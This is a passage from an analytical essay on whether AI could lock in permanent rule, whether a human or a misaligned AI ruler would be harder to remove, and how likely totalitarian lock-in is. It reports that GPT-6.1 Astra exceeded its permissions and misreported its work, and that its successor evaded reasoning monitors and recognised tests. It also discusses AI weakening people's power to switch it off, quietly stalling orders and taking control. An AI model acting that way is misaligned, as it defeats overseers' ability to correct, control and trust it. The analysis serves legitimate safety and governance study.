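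The regime could also have a less informed copy of an AGI check a better informed one. If the less informed copy was given a fair summary of the other's conclusion and was sure that the conclusion broke one of its absolute rules, the regime could treat this as a sign that the other copy's values had drifted. But a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. An AGI asked about a much-changed world would also have to learn a great deal before it could judge anything, and there is no sharp line between learning and a change of values.

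The copies might disagree on some questions however carefully the regime worded them. In that case, Finnveden and colleagues say, a cautious regime could pick a safe answer and keep its AI systems away from the question in future. It could also forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that new cases stopped arising. Ambiguous aims could therefore push the regime towards stagnation without necessarily bringing it down. Robin Hanson's worry that institutions decay with age has less force here, because a regime can restore software to an earlier version, which it cannot do with a ministry.

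### Keeping the AI loyal

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step than about storing the aims or defending the regime. It begins with the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody has solved this for advanced AI, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would need to solve only a fairly easy version, because human-level AI would be enough. The regime could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying how that system worked. The AI's aims could also differ a little from the founders', since an AI that never hands over power may still stay closer to those aims than 50 generations of human heirs would.

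The AI must then stay loyal while it learns. A regime could regularly reset it to a tested version, have other copies approve its decisions, and test it in simulated emergencies. Voting among copies would correct random lapses but not shared flaws, and copies of one system would share most of their flaws. A disloyal system might also behave well until it met a situation that the testers could not simulate. Inspecting its internal computations might reveal the disloyalty, but Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how readable those would be. They know of no convincing reason why total stability should be impossible, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

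### Replacing guards and officials

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up after four days. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the government buildings, but he could not run the country without the cooperation of civil servants and workers.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this obstacle. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems did the work and answered only to the leader, such refusals would do him little harm. *AI-enabled coups* also warns of secret loyalties, where someone involved in building an AI system makes it serve one person while it appears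 to serve the state. This revives the guardianship dilemma, because whoever trains the AI systems that guard a ruler could use them to remove him.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that once loyal machines did every essential task, people could no longer threaten the regime by refusing to work. They would have to attack it, and it could assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, renting computer chips that probably did at least as much computing as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8.3 billion people around the clock would cost $727 trillion a year, or about six times today's world GDP. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the annual cost to between $2.4 trillion and $121 trillion, and AGI would probably make the world much richer as well.

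They doubt that the regime would need so much surveillance. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could defeat it or from leaving for a part of space it did not control, but it could probably let them say what they liked. So the argument for permanence applies better to autocracy than to totalitarian rule, since a ruler with loyal machines has little practical need to control what people believe. Their main doubt about defence is whether the regime could prevent hacking, because one successful attack on such a centralised system might do worldwide damage.

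### Guard or heir

A regime would have to choose between AI that obeys whoever holds office and AI that obeys the founder's constitution. With the first, a later ruler could order the AI to do the opposite of what the founder wanted. The second would preserve the founder's aims, but even he couldn't change them later. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goal they could not later alter.

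A founder might avoid the choice by keeping control during his life and having the constitution take effect when he dies. Human executors can't be relied on to carry out such a plan. In January 1923 Lenin, seriously ill, dictated a note urging the Communist Party to remove Stalin as general secretary. Party leaders discussed it after Lenin's death and kept Stalin in the post. An AI in command of the army could have removed Stalin as Lenin asked.

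A regime could also try to keep its founder alive, but a long life would be of limited use without reliable guards. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would extend the average dictator's time in power by only four years.

MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, combining long life with loyal guards. It is doubtful that the copies would have cooperated, because Stalin was distrustful and, as Finnveden and colleagues note, copies of a human mind might come into conflict if each pursued its own happiness. They expect purpose-built AI to serve better than a copied person.

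A ruling group would also have to agree on which aims to keep fixed, and Finnveden and colleagues consider this a much larger obstacle than the expense. They suggest that AI could help here too, because rivals who do not trust one another could build a system to enforce a compromise. Forethought's essay extends the idea to treaties between countries, provided that each side could verify what the other's AI systems would do. Members of a ruling committee might disagree about religion, economics and the succession but all want to keep outsiders from ever taking power. That shared aim could be enough to make their rule permanent, although they would still have to decide who could update the software.

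### GPT-6.1 Astra

All of this requires AI that reliably follows its instructions. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

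GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, since it was less likely to give up on a hard task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to make a model both push through obstacles and stay within its limits. A dictator would want an AI guard that did both, and might hesitate to upgrade a loyal one if the next version could be less obedient.

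Tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model never went beyond its authorised target in an evaluation OpenAI designed, whereas an earlier model did so 48% of the time. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its instructions more often than earlier models in simulated security tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in those tests, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation. Even so, relying on a single loyalty test could badly mislead a ruler.

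OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post that quotes OpenAI's safety document, says the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Each of these changes would make loyalty harder to verify.

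So in late 2026 a leading developer could not yet count on its best AI to stay within its instructions. This is weaker evidence about what a regime could eventually achieve, because OpenAI was competing for customers and released GPT-6.2 within two months of shelving GPT-6.1, while a world government could take decades. OpenAI also caught the problem in testing before release, as a careful regime might.

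Unlike a company, though, a ruler who has already put a faulty model in control of his army may be unable to withdraw it. A reader commenting on the *AI-enabled coups* report on LessWrong argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power must trust it, and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. A failed attempt at lock-in could therefore leave a misaligned AI in charge.

### The exemption problem

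A surveillance regime created to ban advanced AI would lack the tool that makes permanent rule most plausible, so the argument for lock-in would apply only if the rulers exempted themselves from the ban.

Neither Finnveden and colleagues nor MacAskill estimates how likely this is, so any estimate has to rely on how governments have treated other bans. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. The ban on chemical weapons has a better record. It gives no member special rights, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But chemical weapons are of limited use to a modern army, whereas AGI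 would be useful for almost everything.

The rulers would also benefit from exempting themselves from the ban. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a dominant institution might have to prohibit any AI superior to its own, because its loyal systems could not reliably supervise a much more capable one. A regime that had built AGI for itself would therefore want to keep the ban for everyone else, and would already have the inspectors to enforce it.

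Officials could also have unselfish reasons for using AI to keep a regime's aims fixed. Finnveden and colleagues list a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AGI could preserve. Officials who feared that their successors would let an AI ban lapse might conclude that only an AGI could be trusted to enforce it.

Several things might also hold rulers back. Those who sincerely believed that advanced AI might kill everyone would see building it as a risk to their own lives. A long ban might also have stopped the research needed to make AI obedient and scattered the people who knew how to do it. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each government would watch for cheating by the other, so an exemption would probably have to be joint or secret.

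These considerations suggest that an exemption for AGI is unlikely in the first few years of a treaty between rivals, but more likely than not under a single world authority that lasts for generations. The main reason is that it has to happen only once. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue about stability in general that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave will eventually enter one.

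But the regime might fall before its rulers lifted the ban for themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year the regime has a 2% chance of ending and its rulers have a 0.5% chance of exempting themselves. The chance that the exemption comes first is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or one in five. If the rulers then had an even chance of making the AGI loyal, the overall chance of lock-in would be one in ten. There could therefore be a substantial risk of a regime becoming permanent even if it would otherwise be expected to end fairly soon.

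### Whether weaker AI would be enough

Rulers would almost certainly allow themselves some AI, because enforcing the ban might depend on it. Scher's list of ways to verify restrictions on AI research includes having AI review researchers' code. A ban on new training would also leave existing models in place.

Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability. They do not say which abilities the AI could lack. The table gives a rough judgement of what people would still have to do.

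| Task | What weaker AI could do | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Screen most recordings | Checking alarms and making arrests |
| Interpreting the founders' aims | Apply them to routine cases | Settling hard cases |
| Armed force | Fly drones and pick out targets | Holding cities and maintaining equipment |
| Succession | Assess the candidates | Obeying the one it recommends |

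With weaker AI, the ruler would need fewer people to cooperate but would still need some. Those people could refuse, switch the AI off, or ignore its advice, as a party congress ignored Lenin's note.

If weaker AI halved the historical 13% risk of collapse at a ruler's death, a regime's chance of outlasting 50 rulers would still be only 3.5%, even ignoring every other danger. A 50% chance would require cutting the risk to about 1.4% per death. Weaker AI seems unlikely to achieve that while people still command the army and choose the next ruler.

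Weaker AI could matter more by giving a regime more time, the first stage of what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. A government that used permitted AI to stay in power for 50 years could decide to lift the ban at any point in that period.

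## Whether human rulers would be easier to remove than a misaligned AI

Human rulers grow old, and until they hand policing over to machines, they need helpers who can refuse orders. These are the main reasons to think that human tyranny would be easier to end than rule by a misaligned AI. People have removed human rulers many times, but nobody has experience of removing a ruler much cleverer than everyone else.

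This section compares human rulers with AI custody, in which people survive under the AI's control. Assuming survival favours the AI, because if people were extinct, nobody would be left to remove it. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI able to disempower humanity permanently would plausibly cause human extinction, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

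Once locked in, human rule and AI rule are equally permanent by definition. If machines enforced a dictator's wishes long after his death, the regime would be no easier to remove because he had been human. Any difference must lie in how long the period before lock-in lasts and how likely people are to escape during it.

### Six differences before lock-in

Human rulers die. Four lasting totalitarian rulers have died in office, and two of those deaths led to the end of totalitarian rule. Software doesn't age, and a misaligned AI could copy itself to new machines as the old ones wore out. It might still face a succession problem if it built a more capable replacement, because it might struggle to control that replacement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could guarantee that it would not use advanced AI to trample on other countries, points out that developers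 already struggle to steer one AI system and would presumably find it even harder to steer many generations of them. But unlike a human ruler, who will eventually die, the AI could avoid the problem by not building a successor.

Rulers also need people to work for them. *Liberty by Design*, a personal essay on automation and political power, observes that an institution fails if its workers leave, and claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians. The claim about soldiers is too hopeful. Chinese troops fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989, though the Romanian army changed sides that same year. A misaligned AI would also need people, at least at first, to run power stations and make its chips. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people have leverage over an AI only while they control something it cannot get elsewhere.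 It therefore recommends tracking how much of an AI's labour, chips and power still requires humans, as well as how capable the AI is. Dictators have always depended on human labour, but an AI's dependence could shrink quickly once capable robots existed.

Human rulers quarrel, and insiders have removed most of the authoritarian leaders who lost power by force. Copies of one AI system would have less to quarrel about, since they would share goals. Different AI systems might fight one another, but it isn't clear that people would gain. Quarrels among human rulers would also help their subjects less if one ruler controlled a superintelligent system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", because whoever controlled such a system could subvert any political or military authority. Such a coup might replace one tyrant with another overnight, without anyone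 outside the ruling circle having a say.

Values change between human generations. Gorbachev's generation of officials, for example, had not lived through what Stalin's had. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how AI could prevent such change from having any effect. If governments built the values of 2026 into the systems that allocate resources, those systems could be working against people's preferences by 2050. This could happen under a misaligned AI or under a human government that relied on such systems. Changing values could also make the heirs of a mild regime crueller than its founders, though.

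A dictator is usually no cleverer than the people around him. He has more weapons, more information and a better organisation, but plotters can sometimes turn these against him, as the head of the KGB did in 1964. A misaligned AI that had taken power from all of humanity would already have outmanoeuvred a great many people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to weaken people's power to modify it or switch it off. It could do this by removing people, complying with them, making itself indispensable or influencing their decisions, whichever was easiest. Dictators have a similar incentive but are much worse at most of these methods. The difference would be small if the AI were only slightly more capable than its opponents.

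The last difference is whether anyone inside the system can see that something is wrong. Soviet officials knew about the arrests, and in February 1956 Khrushchev described some of Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the party congress. Control by an AI might be much less obvious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible ending in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any influence over where civilisation is going. They might keep a legal right to switch the AI off but never be able to use it, with every attempt failing for what looked like a good reason.

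A human tyranny could also become hard to recognise. After three or four generations with no free country for comparison, its subjects might think their government was normal. The regime's other weaknesses would diminish as machines replaced soldiers and clerks, so its subjects would need it to end before the replacement was complete.

### A race between collapse and automation

A simple model shows how much this timing matters. Let h be the yearly chance that a human regime ends, and a the yearly chance that it hands enforcement to machines reliable enough to make its rule permanent. For the regime to end in year t, neither event can have happened in the t − 1 years before. The probability of that is

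(1 − h − a)^(t − 1) × h

Adding this up over all years gives the chance that the regime ends before it automates:

h / (h + a)

In the model, both chances stay the same every year, only one of the two events can happen in a given year, and the handover works immediately and cannot be undone. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of ending (h) | Ends first if a = 0.5% | Ends first if a = 1% | Ends first if a = 2% |
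|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 1% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

At 2% and 1%, people have a two-thirds chance of escaping. At 0.5% and 2%, they have only a one-fifth chance.

The chance that a regime ends before it automates depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A regime with a 0.2% chance of ending each year and a 0.1% chance of automating also has a two-thirds chance of ending first, although whichever comes first would take 333 years on average, instead of 33. To last 1,000 years by ordinary means, a regime has to make its yearly chance of ending extremely small, but it can become permanent through machines just by surviving until they are ready.

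The chance of automation would probably change over time. A ban on advanced AI could hold it near zero for a while, which would help the regime's subjects. Suppose the regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, and automation has the same yearly chance of happening, except that nobody can build suitable machines for the first 30 years. The regime then has about a 45% chance of ending during those years. If it survives them, it has an even chance of ending before it is automated. Its total chance of ending before automation is therefore about 73%, compared with 50% without the delay.

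Rulers would have strong reasons to automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Governments of all kinds already delegate a lot to software. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared state AI systems across different types of regime and identified overreliance on automation as one of the features that enable authoritarian control in any of them. The systems did not have to be especially advanced or accurate. This makes some automation of enforcement very likely, but it is weaker evidence for the complete handover in the model, since a ruler might let software sort tax returns and still want human officers in charge of the army.

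The same formula can describe a misaligned AI that has gained control but still needs human workers. Let r be the yearly chance that people regain control and b the yearly chance that the AI stops needing them. If r is 5% and b is 50%, the chance that people regain control before then is r / (r + b), or one in eleven. This is much lower than the overall chance for the tyrant's subjects in the first example, although people would be more than twice as likely to succeed in any given year.

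Even one in eleven may be too optimistic, because an AI able to plan ahead would have reason to behave well until it no longer needed anyone. But people might lose control slowly, by delegating one task after another. If b were only 5%, their chance would rise to one half. The claim that human rule is easier to end therefore assumes that AI would become independent of people quickly and that human rulers would automate slowly.

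### A ban that people could lift

For Ord, losing humanity's potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". His strategy, which the EA Forum post *What is existential security* quotes at length, is for humanity to first bring the risk of existential catastrophe down to a low level and keep reducing it. Humanity should then work out what kind of future would be best, in a period Ord calls the Long Reflection, before committing itself to one.

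Ord illustrates how low the risk would have to be. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

On this view, a government that people can still replace does less lasting damage than one they can't, even if it rules worse in the meantime. This favours a human regime over a misaligned AI if the human regime is more likely to end. But Ord also wants "lasting safeguards" that make it almost impossible for humanity to fail. A worldwide inspectorate might be one of them, and if nobody could abolish it, it could become the kind of lock-in it was supposed to prevent. An inspectorate that stopped plagues but made people too frightened to discuss what sort of future they wanted would also defeat Ord's purpose.

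Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international ban on the research that leads to it. On the book's website, in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they say that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and that one more ban would hardly add to it. Arms control did not lead to totalitarianism, and the treaties they propose would bar governments as well as companies from building superintelligence.

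Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban need not intrude on ordinary people any more than controls on nuclear technology do, provided it comes soon, while advanced AI still needs huge numbers of chips. They accept that in ten years a laptop might be enough if chips and algorithms keep improving, and they want the ban to stop both kinds of improvement.

Members would still need to back the ban with force. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that members might have to attack a country that insisted on going ahead, and that preventing extinction would justify even a war. They expect such attacks to be rare because leaders who understood the danger would not want to die either. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, though an awkward one because international inspectors had to leave Iran soon afterwards.

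Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls Yudkowsky and Soares's view of state power "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". It argues that banning research into such a useful, general-purpose technology, and using militarised international bodies to enforce the ban, would put the world on a permanent war footing. It also disputes their case for expecting disaster, starting with their definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. It objects that understanding the world and acting on it are different abilities, and that the definition combines them and so assumes that a very intelligent AI would try to control events. If that objection is right, the ban would carry much the same political risk but would guard against a less likely disaster.

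The Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* makes the milder claim that controls on an industry need not affect everyone else. The American government closely regulates factories that make the sedative Xanax. This causes extra paperwork for doctors and occasional shortages for patients, but it hasn't led to mass surveillance. The comparison is fair for rules about chip factories and data centres. It is less convincing for a ban that lasts decades, because people could download better algorithms that make the banned AI easier to build, and Xanax production has no equivalent.

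Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the ban would not produce a tyranny, not that people could overthrow one if it did. Their position still supports the case for human control, since governments could lift a ban that turned out to be a mistake, whereas a superintelligence might be impossible to switch off. In a more detailed proposal from the same institute, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. The conditions are sensible, but the United States and China would have the first seats on the council that governs the agreement, and they might find the monitoring useful for other purposes.

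Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt would reduce the danger of human tyranny. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people would control it, and there would be few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. A council of rival governments that tracks chips looks fairly safe by comparison. But this argument supports a narrow ban under a treaty and would not justify a single world authority that watched everyone.

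### Removability and cruelty

How hard a ruler is to remove is a separate question from how badly that ruler treats people. A misaligned AI might be impossible to overthrow even if it were indifferent to people and left alone those who did not get in its way, while a sadistic dictator might torture thousands of people but die of natural causes within ten years.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI taking over the world by itself would be less bad than a person using AI to do so, though he presents this as a rough note.

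Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, because developers reward AI models for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Evolution, by contrast, often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and they can still benefit from both.

However, an average person would not seize the world, and perhaps an average AI wouldn't either. Davidson is much less certain about what future AI systems will value than about what people value, so the worst AI could be far worse than the worst human. In an invented example, people's moral scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems' scores follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the human usurpers average −2.4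 and the AI usurpers −2.9, which is worse even though AI systems are better on average.

Davidson then questions the idea of a single cut-off. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts correction (called corrigibility) and respects other people's rights and freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, but would be weaker evidence that they had given it bad goals. The faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fit this distinction fairly well, since the model exceeded its permissions but OpenAI did not describe it as malicious. The model also misreported what it had done, which counts against Davidson's view that current models are honest.

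Davidson expects the people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and some to be sadistic or vengeful. Althaus and Baumann (2020) give the fullest account of this danger in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They define malevolence by four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that people with these traits often rise to power because they want it badly and their traits may help them get it. One of their examples is Albert Speer's recollection that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the 1944 plotters against him being hanged.

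Althaus and Baumann's worst case is a dictator like Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient AGI and a way to live forever. Nobody could restrain his sadism, and advanced technology might let him cause suffering on a scale no earlier ruler could. His rule would be crueler than an indifferent AI's and no less permanent.

Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to lasting harm is fairly weak. Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great damage, and political instability or extreme ideologies may explain atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann also mention Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose within fairly autocratic systems but followed comparatively good policies.

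How well these arguments apply to a surveillance regime depends on how its rulers gain power. Someone who seizes the system by force is likely to be ruthless. If the system's uses spread gradually, the person in charge may be a cautious official who has never wanted to hurt anyone. But ruthless people would want control of the system, and some of them would join his staff. Screening them out would be difficult because the tests rely mostly on questionnaires and interviews, and Althaus and Baumann warn that clever candidates can lie.

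Davidson says that even a ruthless ruler might show some restraint, because people often behave badly to get ahead, and someone who already ruled a very rich world would have less to gain from doing so. This would not restrain a ruler who enjoyed cruelty for its own sake.

He also doubts part of his own case, because future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for finishing on time or using resources well, with much less training in kindness. An AI with goals like these could fill the future with efficient activity worth almost nothing to people. He still expects some of the training in kindness to have an effect.

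Some people who have compared the two disagree with him. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalls that the question often came up at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering. The commenter and others had concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

Competence creates the sharpest conflict between how safe a ruler would be to live under and how easy it would be to remove. Davidson counts competence in the AI's favour, because a human ruler might make a disastrous error in handling threats or dangerous inventions. But Treisman's study of moves to democracy found that rulers' errors have also been one of the main ways out of dictatorship, so a ruler that made no mistakes would be much harder to remove.

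Suppose a free future is worth 1, permanent rule by an indifferent AI is worth 0, and permanent rule by a human tyrant is worth −x, where x measures how cruel he is. With the earlier figures, people under the AI have a one in eleven chance of regaining a free future, so their prospects are worth about 0.09. If a human regime has a two-thirds chance of ending before it becomes permanent, the prospects of people under it are worth 2/3 − x/3. The human regime is then better unless x is more than about 1.7, meaning that permanent tyranny is considerably worse than freedom is good. If the regime has only a one-fifth chance of ending, it is better only when x is less than about 0.14.

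(These sums ignore suffering before the regime ends, and they treat a free future as equally good after either kind of rule.)

So someone can agree with Davidson without thinking that human rulers would be especially cruel, as long as they expect those rulers to automate quickly. Otherwise, agreeing with him would require believing in something close to Althaus and Baumann's worst case.

*All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that no single party, human or AI, should be in charge, even a good one, and that a model's good personality is no substitute for a democratic process. It says the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints. This is a good reason to prefer several rival powers to a single world ruler of either kind, but it does not help anyone choose between a human ruler and an AI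 one if those powers have already lost.

### When rulers lose control of their AI

Human tyranny could also lead to AI rule if a regime put AI in charge of its police and army and then lost control of it. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent leaders would be especially prone to this, because they tend to take risks and would be more likely to ignore warning signs while building advanced AI.

The methods that make a regime permanent could also make this accident harder to correct. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that many people think reducing the risk of accidents requires the ability to change an AI's goals, and that locking in an AI's behaviour would probably mean suppressing that ability. A dictator who made his AI's goals unchangeable could not fix a mistake in them.

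*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Dictators control people through fear, and a machine with no emotions cannot be frightened into obedience. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and resentful. The argument about fear is only partly convincing, since a regime can control a machine in ways it can't control a general, by inspecting it, retraining it or switching it off. But these methods work only while the AI is too weak to resist them. And resentful citizens could do little against an army of robots, whether people or an AI commanded it.

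Rulers might not notice when they lost control. They could go on signing orders the AI had drafted, and the AI could carry out the ones that suited its goals and quietly delay the rest. The government would look the same to its subjects as it had before.

The earlier model can include this outcome. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a handover has a 50% chance of giving the rulers permanently loyal machines, a 30% chance of leaving the AI in control, and a 20% chance of failing early enough for people to regain control.

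| Outcome | h = 2%, a = 1% | h = 0.5%, a = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The regime ends before any handover | 67% | 20% |
| People regain control during the handover | 7% | 16% |
| Human rule becomes permanent | 17% | 40% |
| AI custody | 10% | 24% |

(The first column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

With these figures, a regime set up to prevent an AI takeover would have a 10% to 25% chance of causing one. The true figure could be far lower if the rulers were genuinely afraid of advanced AI, but they and all their successors would have to stay afraid of it for as long as the regime lasted.

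It is hard to say how an AI that escaped a dictator's control would treat people. Davidson's optimism relies on developers rewarding AI for kindness, but a regime would reward its police AI for finding and crushing opponents. The AI might keep doing this after the rulers had lost control, because it had learned to. It might also turn out kinder than its makers intended and refuse to fire on a crowd, which would make it misaligned with the dictator in a way his subjects might welcome.

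*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* recommends binding AI to future terms while people can still halt the move to more capable, independent systems, because any bargain made later would reflect the AI's greater power. A dictator is less likely than a democracy to do this well, since his engineers may be afraid to tell him that the system is faulty. If he discovered the fault too late, he would need soldiers, technicians and ordinary citizens to help him shut the machines down, but he might already have dismissed the soldiers and disarmed everybody else.

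## Estimates of the risk, and the catastrophe it is weighed against

Few people have estimated the probability of lasting totalitarian rule over the world. Bryan Caplan has suggested 5%, and 80,000 Hours less than 1%. Both call their figures rough, and they are estimating different things.

### Caplan's 5%

In his 2008 chapter, Caplan estimated a 5% probability that a "world totalitarian government" would "emerge during the next one thousand years" and "last for a thousand years or more". When he quoted this estimate on Econlib the same year, he added that readers who feared for their own future because of the chapter were taking him too seriously.

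He also gave figures for particular conditions, which 80,000 Hours reproduces in a note.

| What happens over the next thousand years | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Anything (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| The same screening arrives with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
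| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan's estimate depends heavily on whether the world unites. His figures also imply that he thought this fairly unlikely. If p is the chance that the number of countries falls to one, and every other outcome carries a risk of at least 0.1%, then p × 25% + (1 − p) × 0.1% cannot be more than 5%, so p is at most about 20%. Even in a united world, he gave a thousand-year tyranny only a 25% chance.

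### The 80,000 Hours calculation

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

1. There is a 25% chance that new technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible for rulers to entrench themselves.
2. If it does, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries.
3. If somebody tries, there is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

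The product is about 0.3%, or roughly one in 320. The published summary gives only "below 1%", which is sensible given how uncertain the three guesses are. Doubling all three would raise the product to 2.5%, and halving them would lower it to 0.04%.

The 5% in the last step is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. A ruler who captured an existing world government would face no outside resistance, so the 5% is not an estimate of the risk from building a world government.

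Caplan's estimate covers regimes that arise at any time in a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours' covers only about a century. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century, close to 80,000 Hours' 0.3%. But the two estimates also cover different kinds of regime. Caplan's must rule the world and last at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours considers rule that lasts indefinitely, and it includes regimes that dominate only a substantial part of the world. Its calculation also depends on new technology, whereas Caplan's would include a tyranny that lasted without it. The two numbers could therefore both be right, or be close only by coincidence.

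### How long autocracies and states have lasted

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz record 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Within that period, these regimes ruled for a total of 4,587 years, or about 16 years each. Their average lifespan was longer, because the count leaves out years before 1946 or after 2010.

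If all 280 regimes had ended in that period, the yearly chance of ending would have been 6.1%. Some were still in power in 2010, so the real rate was lower. Levitsky and Way's figures for non-revolutionary autocracies imply a rate of 5.4%, which is consistent with this.

These rates make autocracy look more fragile than it is for the people living under it. Geddes and colleagues treat a regime as ended when a different group takes control under different rules, as happened in Iran when clerics replaced the Shah in 1979. More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy. In a world surveillance state, the new rulers would also inherit the cameras and files. If each breakdown had an even chance of bringing democracy, people would live under two autocratic regimes on average before reaching democracy.

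*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The paper used survival analysis, a method doctors use to study the risk of death at different ages. Its main sample was 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

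The website Resilience explains that an earlier study of 42 empires had found the same risk at every age. The larger sample did not show this pattern, and neither did a second database of 291 societies. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible reasons why states weaken with age, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense.

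This pattern is the opposite of lock-in escape velocity, in which a regime becomes safer the longer it lasts. Fragile states tend to fall early, so a mixed group of states should appear to get safer as it ages, even if no individual state does. The study found rising risk despite this effect, so the evidence for the pattern is stronger than it might seem. The later levelling-off may mean only that the sturdiest states were left.

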